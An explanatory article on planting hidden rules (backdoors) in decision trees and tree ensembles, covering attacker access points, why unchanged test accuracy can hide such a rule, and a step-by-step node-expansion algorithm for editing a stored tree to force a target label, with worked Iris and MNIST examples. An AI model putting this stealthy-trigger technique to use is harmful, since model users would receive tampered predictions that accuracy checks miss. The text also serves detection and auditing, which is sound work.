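# Hidden rules in decision trees that leave test accuracy unchanged

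## Decision trees, tree ensembles and hidden rules

A decision tree is a machine learning model that labels an input by applying a sequence of simple tests, each on one measured quantity, or feature. A tree for loan applications might test income first, then existing debt, and end at "approve" or "refuse". Most practical systems combine many trees into an ensemble, such as a random forest or a gradient-boosted model. These ensembles are common wherever data comes in tables, such as in medical diagnosis and network intrusion detection. Neural networks pretrained on tables now lead the benchmarks, but *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses the boosted-tree library CatBoost as a strong baseline.

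A backdoor is behavior that someone adds to a trained model without its user's knowledge. In a decision tree, it is a hidden rule that forces a chosen label, called the target label, whenever certain features lie in chosen ranges. The altered model may score as well as the original on ordinary test data, in which case an accuracy check will not reveal the rule. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, gave methods for adding such rules to trees and ensembles and for recovering them.

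### How a tree classifies

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold. The input goes left if the feature's value is at or below the threshold and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The training algorithm uses labeled examples to choose the features and thresholds so that the leaves separate the classes well.

A path is the sequence of tests from the root to one leaf. Every input follows exactly one path, so a list of the paths completely describes the tree. Huang and colleagues use a small tree for the Iris dataset, which contains 150 flowers from three species (setosa, versicolor and virginica) and has four features, the length and width of the sepals and petals. They train on 112 flowers and test on the other 38. The table lists the eight paths of their tree, with PL for petal length, PW for petal width and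 SW for sepal width, in centimeters.

| Path | Tests, from root to leaf | Ranges that remain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PL ≤ 2.6 | PL ≤ 2.6 | setosa |
| 2 | PL > 2.6, PW ≤ 1.75, PL ≤ 4.95, PW ≤ 1.65 | 2.6 < PL ≤ 4.95; PW ≤ 1.65 | versicolor |
| 3 | PL > 2.6, PW ≤ 1.75, PL > 4.95, PW ≤ 1.55 | PL > 4.95; PW ≤ 1.55 | virginica |
| 4 | PL > 2.6, PW ≤ 1.75, PL ≤ 4.95, PW > 1.65 | 2.6 < PL ≤ 4.95; 1.65 < PW ≤ 1.75 | virginica |
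| 5 | PL > 2.6, PW ≤ 1.75, PL > 4.95, PW > 1.55 | PL > 4.95; 1.55 < PW ≤ 1.75 | versicolor |
| 6 | PL > 2.6, PW > 1.75, PL > 4.85 | PL > 4.85; PW > 1.75 | virginica |
| 7 | PL > 2.6, PW > 1.75, PL ≤ 4.85, SW ≤ 3.1 | 2.6 < PL ≤ 4.85; PW > 1.75; SW ≤ 3.1 | virginica |
| 8 | PL > 2.6, PW > 1.75, PL ≤ 4.85, SW > 3.1 | 2.6 < PL ≤ 4.85; PW > 1.75; SW > 3.1 | versicolor |

A flower with petals 4.5 cm long and 1.4 cm wide goes right at the root, because 4.5 is more than 2.6. It then goes left three times and ends on path 2, which classifies it as a versicolor.

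The third column shows why a path describes a box. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the procedure. The box starts at the root with no limits on any feature, and each test then updates the interval of one feature. The left branch lowers the upper end to the threshold if it was higher, and the right branch raises the lower end to the threshold if it was lower. On path 2, the first test sets a lower limit of 2.6 on petal length, the second sets an upper limit of 1.75 on petal width, and the third sets an upper limit of 4.95 on petal length. The fourth lowers the upper limit on petal width to 1.65, which makes the earlier limit of 1.75 redundant. The four tests limit only these two features, leaving sepal width and sepal length free. No path in this tree tests sepal length.

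Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so the boxes of one tree cover the whole input space without overlapping. One pass through the tree finds them all, in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

### Forests vote, boosted ensembles add

Single trees are unstable, so changing a few training examples can produce quite a different tree. A random forest reduces this problem by training many trees, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data, often with only a random subset of the features available at each split. The trees make partly different errors, and some of these cancel out.

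Huang and colleagues combine the trees by a vote. For an ensemble M of n trees T₁ to Tₙ, the label of an input x is

M(x) = the label y for which the number of trees with Tᵢ(x) = y is largest.

If 48 trees out of 100 output versicolor, 40 virginica and 12 setosa, the forest outputs versicolor. According to *Ensembles*, a chapter in the manual of the popular Python library scikit-learn, the library departs from the original random forest design and averages the trees' class probabilities instead. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two trees give class A a probability of 0.55 and a third gives it 0.05. Class A wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is only 0.38, so class B wins under averaging. Whether a hidden rule in some of the trees determines the forest's output can therefore depend on the probabilities the other trees assign as well as on how many other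 trees there are.

In a gradient-boosted ensemble, the leaves hold numerical scores instead of labels. Training adds one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To classify an input, the model adds up the scores of the leaves the input reaches, one per tree. For two classes, the sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability. For example, leaf scores of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4 add up to 0.9, which gives a probability of about 0.71 for the positive class. With more classes, each round of training builds one tree per class.

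Random forests and boosted ensembles are the same kind of model and differ only in how they are trained, as *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the boosting library XGBoost, explains. Chen and colleagues can therefore use one formula for both in the two-class case, the sign of a sum of leaf values. Huang and colleagues rely on this similarity to argue that their way of editing trees should also work for boosted models, though their own experiments use only random forests.

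A joint path consists of one path from each tree. Its box is the overlap of the individual paths' boxes. If this overlap is empty, no input can follow the joint path.

### The form of a hidden rule

Huang and colleagues write a rule as a conjunction of ranges that implies a label:

(f₁ ∈ [l₁, u₁]) ∧ (f₂ ∈ [l₂, u₂]) ∧ … ∧ (fₖ ∈ [lₖ, uₖ]) ⇒ y

Here f₁ to fₖ are the features named in the rule, l and u are the smallest and largest values allowed for each, ∧ means "and", and y is the target label. Features not named in the rule may take any value. In *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) informally call such a rule a "shortcut" to a chosen prediction. One of their rules, for data from smartphone motion sensors, fixes three of the 561 features and forces class 5, one of six physical activities.

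A hidden rule has the same form as a path in a decision tree, which is a set of limits on features followed by a label. A tree can therefore hold a hidden rule exactly, using ordinary tests and an ordinary leaf. The limits define a box in feature space. Training places a tree's boxes where they help to separate the examples, while someone who adds a hidden rule can put its box anywhere, including across several existing leaves.

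The Iris example shows such a case. The rule that Huang and colleagues want to add is

(sepal width = 2.5) ∧ (petal width = 0.7) ⇒ versicolor.

Each range is now a single value, and petal length can vary freely. In the unaltered tree, a flower with these two values follows path 1, 2 or 3, depending on its petal length. The tree classifies it as setosa up to 2.6 cm, as versicolor from there to 4.95 cm, and as virginica beyond that. The tree's output already matches the rule in the middle range, so an edit has to change the outcome only in the other two.

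The same formula covers the best-known kind of backdoor, a small mark on an image. In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 features, with gray levels rescaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Huang and colleagues take a white patch of four pixels near the bottom right corner as the trigger:

f₍₂₄,₂₅₎, f₍₂₄,₂₆₎, f₍₂₅,₂₅₎, f₍₂₅,₂₆₎ ∈ [1 − ε, 1] ⇒ digit 8

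The subscripts are pixel coordinates and ε is a small number. With ε = 0.05, each of the four pixels needs an original gray level of at least 243 out of 255. The other 780 pixels don't matter, so a 3 or a 7 with the patch is classified as an 8.

A triggered input is one whose features someone has moved into the rule's ranges. Huang and colleagues change the input as little as possible. They leave a feature unchanged if it is already in its range, and otherwise move it to the nearest end of that range.

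### Who could plant a rule

Huang and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker, an operator who trains models and an outsider who manages to modify one. Each attacker's options depend on the stage they can reach. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in neural networks for tabular data, lists three entry points, which trees also have: the training data, the training code and the parameters of the finished model.

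A hired training service receives a customer's dataset, controls all three stages, and returns a model. It can add triggered examples with the target label to the data and train again (the retraining method), or add nodes to the finished trees (the direct edit). But the customer still has the original data and could train a second model for comparison.

Buyers of a ready-made model usually have only the model file and whatever test data they can collect, because the supplier chose both the training data and the training procedure. Such models are easy to share. Berthier and colleagues offer downloadable trees and forests that already contain a hidden rule, openly labeled as attacked, so that users of their software can practice on them.

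An employee or intruder with access to the stored model file can change the model without influencing its training. According to XGBoost's *Introduction to Model IO*, the file lists, for every tree, the features that the nodes test, the thresholds, and the links from each node to its left and right child. Editing these lists changes the model and requires no training data. The manual warns users to load only files that XGBoost itself produced, since others may cause crashes or undefined behavior. This warning is about compatibility, and a file that loads without errors may still contain altered trees.

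Huang and colleagues call their retraining method "black-box" because the operator cannot access the training algorithm, though the operator can inspect the finished model. In security research, the term often describes a stricter setting in which an attacker can only send inputs to a model and observe the outputs. The retraining method would not work in that setting, because it inspects the tree's paths after every round of training to decide which examples to add next. Someone who only contributes a few rows to a shared dataset has much less access than the method requires. In the same paper, "white-box" means that the operator can modify the tree directly.

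### Three tests of a successful embedding

Huang and colleagues judge an added rule by preservation, verifiability and stealthiness. Let M be the original model, M′ the altered one, D a clean test set (one with no inputs changed to trigger the rule), and D* the same set with every input changed to trigger it.

Preservation means that accuracy on clean data stays comparable:

acc(M, D) − acc(M′, D) ≤ αₚ

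The definition does not set a value for the threshold αₚ, and the number of extra errors a given threshold allows depends on the size of the test set. With the 38 test flowers of the Iris data, one additional error lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, so any smaller threshold allows no net increase in errors. On Cod-RNA, a dataset about RNA sequences with 271,617 test examples, a threshold of 0.1 percentage points would allow 271 additional errors. The criterion also compares only total accuracy, so a hidden rule can satisfy it even if the two models disagree on some inputs.

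Verifiability is stricter:

acc(M′, D*) = 1

The correct answer on D* is by definition the target label, so every triggered input has to receive it. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran triggered inputs through single trees that they had not altered. Averaged over 20 random rules, 36.8% of the flowers and 9.3% of the digits got the target label, close to chance for three species and ten digits.

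Stealthiness requires that M and M′ be hard to tell apart. It has no formula, and Huang and colleagues treat it pragmatically as the ability to evade detection. Any judgement of stealthiness therefore depends on which detection methods have been tried and on what counts as detection. An inspector may only want to know whether something is wrong with a model, or may want to recover the rule itself, including its features, ranges and target label, which is harder.

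Only an attacker needs stealthiness. When the technique is used openly, preservation and verifiability are enough. For example, a hospital might want to add a diagnostic rule that its doctors know to be right but that a model can't learn from the hospital's few patient records. Huang and colleagues present the Iris rule above as expert knowledge of this kind.

Their other benign use is local robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change its label. For an input x and a distance d, the rule is

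(fᵢ ∈ [fᵢ(x) − d, fᵢ(x) + d] for every feature i) ⇒ M(x)

where fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i in x. Unlike the white patch, this rule names every feature, and its box is a small cube around one known example. It makes the model's existing label permanent there, so that label had better be correct.

Huang and colleagues tried this on six datasets. They picked 200 training examples from each dataset and sampled roughly 50,000 slightly altered copies of each example. In the original forests, between 72.5% and 95.6% of the copies passed, depending on the dataset. After a direct edit, all the copies passed on every dataset. Clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point or less on five datasets and by 1.6 points on the sixth, a collection of malware records. The retraining method did not reduce clean accuracy, but all the copies passed only on the malware data. On the other datasets, between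 93.2% and 99.7% passed.

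## When a hidden rule leaves test accuracy unchanged

A hidden rule can affect a model's test accuracy only through the clean inputs whose predicted label it changes. If there are few of these, accuracy barely changes, whatever the rule does to triggered inputs. Accuracy can also stay the same when many predictions change, because the rule may correct as many errors as it introduces.

### The change in accuracy

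Let R be the disagreement region, the set of all inputs to which the original model M and the altered model M′ give different labels. A model's accuracy is the probability that a random clean input gets its true label. This probability has one part from inputs in R and one from inputs outside it:

acc(M) = P(in R and M correct) + P(outside R and M correct)

acc(M′) = P(in R and M′ correct) + P(outside R and M′ correct)

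Outside R both models give the same label, so the last terms are equal and cancel when we subtract:

acc(M) − acc(M′) = P(in R and M correct) − P(in R and M′ correct)

Neither term on the right can exceed P(R), the share of clean inputs that lie in R, so accuracy can rise or fall by at most P(R). The same equation holds for a particular test set, with shares of the test set in place of probabilities.

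Suppose R contains 1% of clean inputs. If M is right on 90% of them and M′ is right on the other 10%, accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. If each model is right on half of them, accuracy doesn't change, although 1% of clean inputs now get a different label.

In a single tree with one directly edited rule, M′ gives the target label everywhere in R, so the last term is the share of clean inputs that lie in R and belong to the target class. Huang and colleagues note that a clean input may satisfy the rule by chance, in which case the altered tree will misclassify it unless the target label is correct.

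With two classes, every changed prediction either corrects an error or creates one. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, give the same formula in terms of counts and show a case where the two effects cancel. They asked a small vision-language model 64 yes-or-no questions about images, then shuffled the order in which the model received the pieces of each image. It answered 50 questions correctly each time, but four answers changed, of which two became correct and two became wrong. With more than two classes, a prediction can also change from one wrong class to another without affecting accuracy.

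### Equal scores and equal behavior

Saying that a hidden rule leaves accuracy unchanged can mean three things. The weakest is preservation, which means that the model with the rule scores within the tolerance αₚ of the original model. A stricter meaning is that the two models score exactly the same on a given test set. The strictest is that they give the same output for every input outside the rule's ranges.

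Models that give the same labels have the same accuracy, but the reverse isn't always true. The two are easy to confuse. *CatBack*, for example, requires that accuracy on clean data stay nearly unchanged and treats this as equivalent to both models giving nearly the same outputs on clean inputs.

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) study predictive churn, the share of inputs on which two models disagree. On clean data this is P(R). In their example, one model is 90% accurate and the other 91%. The two disagree on 1% of inputs if the second only corrects some of the first's errors, but on 19% if they never err on the same input.

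*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the share of inputs on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Test accuracy therefore reveals more about the behavior of an accurate model than of a poor one. Two digit classifiers that are both 94.3% accurate can disagree on at most 11.4% of clean images, while two malware classifiers that are both 71% accurate could disagree on as many as 58% of records.

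Large effects in opposite directions do cancel in practice. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added meaningless text before benchmark questions for language models. GPT-4.1's average score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, did not change. But its accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, and gains on other questions offset this loss.

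For a hidden rule, "perfect on clean data" means that M′ is no less accurate than M on that data, not that it is 100% accurate. Huang and colleagues' malware forest was 71.0% accurate before and after they added a single rule, so its accuracy was preserved to three digits even though it gets 29% of clean records wrong.

Even if the models agreed on all clean data, they could still differ on other inputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three standards for stolen copies of models. A copy has high task accuracy if it is often right, and high fidelity if it usually gives the same label as the original, including the same mistakes. It is functionally equivalent only if it matches the original on all possible inputs, even those that would never occur in the data. A model with a working hidden rule is never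 functionally equivalent to the same model without the rule, but it can still have high task accuracy and high fidelity.

The strictest of the three claims can also fail, because a hidden rule may change labels outside its own ranges. Each of Huang and colleagues' direct edits checks only one of the rule's features. Their Iris rule specifies a sepal width of 2.5 cm and a petal width of 0.7 cm. If the edit on path 1 checks only sepal width, a flower with a sepal width of 2.5 cm and petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide changes from setosa to versicolor, although its petal width is far from 0.7 cm. None of the 50 setosas in the dataset has a sepal width of 2.5 cm, so this edit would not affect accuracy on the dataset. But one setosa has a sepal width of 2.3 cm and another has 2.9 cm, so such a flower could easily exist.

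### What a finite test set can miss

Suppose R holds a share p of clean data, and someone draws n test inputs independently from the same source. Each input misses R with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

In that case M and M′ give the same label to every test input, so their scores are identical. The table shows the formula's values for the sizes of the MNIST and Iris test sets.

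| Test inputs (n) | Share of clean data in R (p) | Expected number in R | Probability that all miss R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (MNIST) | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 (MNIST) | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 (MNIST) | 0.0003 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 38 (Iris) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.46 |

A test set of 10,000 images will probably include none from a region that holds one image in 100,000, but will probably include at least one from a region that holds three in 10,000. If a test set has only 38 flowers, a rule that changes the label of one flower in fifty has almost an even chance of not affecting the test results.

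The score is even more likely to stay the same than these figures imply, because the hidden rule may correct as many test inputs in R as it gets newly wrong, or only change one wrong label to another. Each test input in R that becomes an error lowers the score on 10,000 images by just 0.01 percentage points.

The formula also assumes that the choice of rule did not depend on the test inputs. A supplier who has the customer's test set can check whether any of its examples fall in R, so an inspector should use data the supplier has never had.

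Buyers often do not have M, so they can't tell an error that the rule caused from an ordinary one. Training a second model for comparison helps only a little, since two honestly trained trees can also disagree on many inputs.

### Why narrow ranges cost so little

A rule that names several features needs all of them to be in range at once. If three ranges each cover 1% of clean inputs and the features are independent, the share that meets all three conditions is

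0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one input in a million. If R is no larger than this, a test set of 10,000 will miss it with a probability of 0.99. Each further range of this width makes the share a hundred times smaller. The attacker gives up nothing in return, because whoever prepares a triggered input can set all the features at will.

Real features are rarely independent, however, so multiplying the shares can be badly wrong. In the Iris data, a third of the flowers have petals no longer than 1.9 cm, and a third have petals no wider than 0.6 cm. Multiplication predicts that one flower in nine, or about 17 of the 150, meets both conditions. The actual number is 50, because each condition picks out exactly the setosas. Multiplication can also overestimate the number. Two thirds of the flowers have petals at least 1 cm wide, so it predicts about 33 flowers with petals that wide and no longer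 than 1.9 cm, but there are none.

The only safe upper limit on a rule's coverage is the share of clean inputs in its narrowest range. If a rule has three ranges that each contain 1% of clean inputs, it may cover anywhere from 0% to 1% of them, and the upper figure is ten thousand times the estimate for independent features. Suppose half the inputs in the first range are also in the second, and half of those are in the third. The rule then covers 0.25% of clean inputs, or about 25 in a test set of 10,000.

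Multiplying frequencies can give far too low an estimate for image patches too, because a pen stroke that covers one pixel usually covers its neighbors. If each of four neighboring pixels is white in one image out of a thousand, multiplication gives one image in a trillion for all four, but the true share could be as high as one in a thousand. To find out how much a rule lowers test accuracy, one has to count the clean examples that satisfy all its conditions together.

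The size of R also depends on how the tree stores the rule. In this example, an edit that checks only one feature can change the label of up to 1% of clean inputs, even if only one in a million matches the full rule.

### Where accuracy does fall

Accuracy falls measurably when the rules cover places where clean data is common. This happened in Huang and colleagues' local-robustness experiment, whose rules covered the neighborhoods of 200 training examples. The table shows their forests' accuracy on clean test data, in percent.

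| Dataset | Test examples | Original forest | After direct edit | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 38 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Breast cancer | 171 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| Cod-RNA | 271,617 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 96.1 |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| Sensorless (faults in electric drives) | 10,000 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Malware | 21,000 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |

The clearest loss is on the malware data, where accuracy fell from 0.710 to 0.694, or about 336 more errors on 21,000 records. The predicted label must therefore have changed for at least 1.6% of the test records, and the true number may be much higher. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 0.952 to 0.947, a difference of about one test case out of 171, which is too small to support any conclusion.

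The edit changed the label of more than a quarter of the slightly altered copies in the malware dataset, compared with less than a tenth in each of the other datasets, which is probably why the malware forest lost the most accuracy. Some genuine records near those copies presumably belonged to the other class, and the original forest had classified them correctly.

On MNIST, retraining raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. By the same formula, the model's predictions must have changed on at least 40 of the 10,000 test digits, so a higher score is also evidence that the model's behavior has changed.

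Adding triggered examples to the training data can slightly raise or lower a model's accuracy on clean data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a random forest trained on MNIST gave the target label to every triggered image, whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data was poisoned. Its clean accuracy was 0.05 points above the baseline at 5% and 0.5 points below it at 20%. The largest loss from any backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was 3.3 points, in a linear classifier with 20% poisoned data. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice a loss of 3.3 points, but probably not a loss of half a point.

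### What a clean score can certify

If an inspector has both models and finds no disagreement on n clean inputs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for P(R) is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same limit for the risk when there are no cases among n patients, and explains that seeing no cases does not prove that a drug is harmless. The rule works because the miss probability, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 0.05 when p is close to 3/n.

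For the 38 Iris flowers, the limit is about 8%, so the disagreement region could be large even with perfect agreement. The limit is 0.03% for the MNIST test set and about 0.001% for Cod-RNA. An equal score is weaker evidence than perfect agreement and does not justify these limits, because newly correct predictions may have offset newly wrong ones.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds nothing should change one's beliefs. The paper is about tests for harmful outputs from AI models, but its formula also applies here. If an inspector initially thinks it equally likely that R is empty and that it holds a share p of clean data, n comparisons without a disagreement multiply the odds that R holds this share by (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 comparisons, the probability falls from 50% to about 5% if p is 0.0003, but only to 47.5% if p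 is 0.00001. For a region of one input in a million, reaching 5% would take about three million comparisons.

All these limits concern clean data. They bound how often the altered model will surprise an ordinary user, but not what an attacker can do. An attacker can reach a region every time, even if only one in a million ordinary inputs falls in it.

Kaur also finds that one test that sharply separates the two hypotheses is more useful than many weak ones. Random queries are weak tests for narrow rules. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small neural networks give a nonzero output only when k features take particular values, so finding this output can require trying every combination. Four pixels with 256 gray levels each have about 4.3 billion combinations. With a decision tree, an inspector who has the model file can read the thresholds directly, without waiting for an input to reach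 the altered leaf.

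## Adding the rule to a single tree by direct editing

Someone who can modify a stored decision tree can add a hidden rule without any training data. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm for this, and Berthier and colleagues include it in a free tool, EKiML. The algorithm finds the paths that a triggered input could follow, then adds nodes wherever such a path ends in a label other than the target. By contrast, *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes how to add a backdoor to a finished boosted model by updating it with triggered examples.

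### Which paths a triggered input can follow

Huang and colleagues sort a tree's paths into three sets. An unrelated path tests none of the rule's features. A compatible path tests at least one of them, and some inputs satisfy both the path and the rule. A contradictory path also tests at least one, but no input can satisfy both the path and the rule.

Sorting the paths is easy because a path and a rule are both lists of intervals. For each feature they share, one checks whether the two intervals overlap. If any pair doesn't overlap, the path is contradictory.

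In the Iris example, the rule is that a sepal width of 2.5 cm and a petal width of 0.7 cm imply versicolor. Path 1 tests only petal length, so it is unrelated. Paths 2 and 3 allow petal widths up to 1.65 and 1.55 cm, so they are compatible. The other five paths require a petal width above 1.55 cm, so they are contradictory. A sepal width of 2.5 cm meets path 7's sepal condition, but that path also requires a petal width above 1.75 cm.

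A triggered input satisfies the whole rule, so it can't follow a contradictory path and must follow an unrelated or compatible one. If all unrelated and compatible paths end in the target label, every triggered input gets that label, and the embedding is verifiable.

The condition is also necessary if the rule must work for every possible triggered input, because at least one such input follows each unrelated or compatible path. On a particular test set, all triggered inputs may get the target label even if an unsuitable path remains, as long as none of them follows that path.

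An unlearned path is an unrelated or compatible path that ends in some other label. In the Iris tree, the unlearned paths are path 1 (setosa) and path 3 (virginica).

The crudest fix would be to relabel these two leaves as versicolor. That would satisfy verifiability, but the tree would misclassify 53 flowers that it now gets right, because all 50 setosas in the dataset follow path 1 and three virginicas follow path 3.

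### Cutting a thin range out of one feature

The algorithm instead inserts two tests above an existing node. Let f be one of the rule's features, b the value that the rule gives it, and ε a small margin. The new tests are f ≤ b − ε and f ≤ b + ε, and together they produce three outcomes:

f ≤ b − ε → old subtree

b − ε < f ≤ b + ε → new leaf with the target label

f > b + ε → old subtree

Inputs outside the thin range continue into the old subtree and get the same label as before, while inputs inside the range go to the new leaf. Huang and colleagues call this step a node expansion. It turns an unlearned path into two contradictory paths, which exclude the rule's value, and one path that ends in the target label.

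The same construction works for a range [l, u], because the margins on the two sides of b can differ. An input exactly at a threshold goes left, so the first threshold must be slightly below l. Otherwise, a triggered input at l would continue into the old subtree.

The expansion adds two test nodes and a leaf. Two branches now lead to the original subtree, but each node in a strict tree has only one parent, so a file format that enforces this needs a second copy of the subtree. If k paths ran through the original node, 2k + 1 run through the expanded one.

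### Choosing where to expand the tree

The algorithm handles the unlearned paths one at a time:

1. It starts at the leaf of an unlearned path.
2. It accepts the current node as a candidate if every path through that node is unlearned and the subtree below leaves at least one of the rule's features untested.
3. It moves to the parent and repeats the check, stopping at the first node that fails.
4. It picks a candidate at random, picks one of the rule's features that the subtree below does not test, and expands the candidate using that feature.
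5. It removes all the paths through the expanded node from the list of unlearned paths and takes the next path on the list.

The published pseudocode shortens its list of the rule's features during the climb and never restores it. A working version must restore the full list for each path and each candidate, or it may run out of features to choose from.

Moving up the tree from the leaves before editing reduces the number of edits. If four unlearned paths run through the same node, expanding that node once handles all four, while editing at the leaves would take four expansions. Huang and colleagues also move up the tree because pruning can easily remove an edit at a leaf.

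The climb stops below any node with a path that already gives triggered inputs the target label. Editing such a path would be redundant, and if an earlier expansion created it, a second expansion above it would needlessly add two more levels to the tree.

Contradictory paths stop the climb because only clean inputs follow them, and an expansion above them could change those inputs' labels. For example, eight flowers in the Iris dataset have a sepal width of 2.5 cm. If the sepal-width tests were at the root of the tree, the four versicolors among them would keep their label, but the tree would mislabel the four virginicas, which it now classifies correctly, as versicolors.

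An expansion above a contradictory path can also create leaves that no input can reach. The last test on path 3 is whether petal width is at most 1.55 cm, and flowers that fail it go to path 5. If someone inserted a petal-width cut around 0.7 cm just above this test, with a margin of 0.05 cm, flowers with petals up to 0.65 cm wide would go into one copy of the old subtree. In that copy, path 5 would require a petal width both at most 0.65 cm and above 1.55 cm, so no flower could reach its leaf.

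The climb also stops when the subtree below tests every feature in the rule. Any new cut there would repeat a feature that the tree tests further down, and could again make some leaves unreachable. Going higher can't help, because a parent's subtree contains its child's subtree.

Under these conditions, adding a rule deepens the tree by at most two levels. An expansion pushes the old subtree down one level on the low side of the cut and two on the high side, and the algorithm expands each path only once. The limit applies to each rule separately, so nine rules could add as many as 18 levels.

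### Editing the Iris tree

In the Iris tree, the algorithm cannot climb above the leaf of path 1 or path 3. The parent of path 1's leaf is the root, which all eight paths share. The parent of path 3's leaf also leads to path 5, which is contradictory. The algorithm must therefore expand the two leaves themselves, and it can use either of the rule's features for each. The table shows all four options and the real flower closest to each cut.

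| Path | Feature tested | Inputs that become versicolor | Flowers on the path | Closest value among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sepal width | Petal length ≤ 2.6, sepal width near 2.5 | 50 setosas | 2.3 |
| 1 | Petal width | Petal length ≤ 2.6, petal width near 0.7 | 50 setosas | 0.6 |
| 3 | Sepal width | Petal length > 4.95, petal width ≤ 1.55, sepal width near 2.5 | 3 virginicas | 2.6 |
| 3 | Petal width | Petal length > 4.95, petal width near 0.7 | 3 virginicas | 1.4 |

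With a margin below 0.1 cm, none of the 150 flowers changes label, whichever features the algorithm picks, so the two models have the same accuracy on the whole dataset. A margin of 0.1 cm would be too wide for the sepal-width cut on path 3, where it would relabel the virginica with a sepal width of 2.6 cm as versicolor.

To check verifiability, one can set the sepal width of all 150 flowers to 2.5 cm and the petal width to 0.7 cm, leaving the other measurements unchanged. Petal length then decides the path. The 50 setosas follow path 1, 54 flowers follow path 2 and 46 follow path 3. The original tree labels only the 54 on path 2 as versicolor, while the edited tree labels all 150 as versicolor.

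The edited tree has twelve paths instead of eight. Its longest path has six tests instead of four, because path 3 already had four and expanding its leaf added two more.

### The cost of testing one feature

Each expansion in the table tests only one of the rule's features, so the edited tree relabels more inputs than the full rule covers. The feature that an edit leaves out can still matter, because the tree's original tests may use it. For example, one virginica in the dataset has a sepal width of 2.5 cm and petals 5.8 cm long and 1.8 cm wide. If both edits test sepal width, this flower already meets that condition, but it follows path 6 and is still classified as virginica. Changing its petal width to 0.7 cm moves it to path 3, where the sepal-width test sends it to the new leaf.

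An editor could follow the rule exactly by putting a second pair of tests inside the first thin range, so that only inputs meeting both conditions reach the new leaf. But each feature needs two tests, so a rule with k features could add 2k levels to a path. A local-robustness rule for an MNIST image covers all 784 pixels and could add 1,568 levels. Huang and colleagues compromise between preservation and stealthiness by putting only part of the rule into each tree. In an ensemble, different trees can test different parts.

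This compromise affects more clean inputs when the tested value is common. Pixels near the corner of an MNIST image, for example, are nearly always black. If the edit tested only whether one of these pixels was black, almost every image that reached the expanded node would get the target label, whereas testing whether the pixel was white would affect almost no clean images. The algorithm picks the feature at random and does not check how many clean inputs fall in the rule's range for it.

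### Results on six datasets

Huang and colleagues tested the direct edit on six datasets, with 20 random rules for each. To make a rule, they picked some features at random, gave each a random value between its minimum and maximum in the training data, and picked a random target label. The table shows averages over the 20 rules.

| Dataset | Unlearned paths | Edits | Depth before | Depth after | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Time (seconds) |
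|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4 | 6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 0.001 |
| Breast cancer | 7.9 | 3.1 | 5 | 7 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 0.004 |
| Cod-RNA | 409 | 3.3 | 20 | 22 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | 3,130 | 3.6 | 20 | 22 | 88.1 | 88.0 | 18.1 |
| Sensorless | 424 | 3.5 | 20 | 22 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 2.4 |
| Malware | 1,505 | 3.7 | 20 | 22 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 4.0 |

After the edit, the trees gave the target label to every triggered input on all six datasets. The original trees had done so for at most 58.2% of these inputs on any dataset.

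Clean accuracy fell only on MNIST, by 0.1 percentage points, or roughly ten more errors on 10,000 test images. Rounding could hide smaller losses on the other datasets. On the malware data, for example, ten more errors per rule would lower accuracy by less than 0.05 points. The Iris result is more exact because one net error in one of the 20 runs would have lowered the average by 0.13 points, enough to change the last digit in the table. Any gains and losses on Iris must therefore have cancelled out.

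Random rules are a fairly easy test of whether accuracy is preserved. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are close to black or white, so a random gray level is rare in clean images, and a thin cut around it affects few of them. The experiment does not show what would happen with a rule that specifies common values. The worst rule could also reduce accuracy much more than the average suggests. If one rule lowered accuracy by one percentage point and the other 19 had no effect, average accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points.

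Each edit handled many unlearned paths at once, on average about 870 on MNIST and 120 on Cod-RNA, so the method is fast even for large trees. On an ordinary PC, the MNIST edit took 18 seconds, while retraining took 255.

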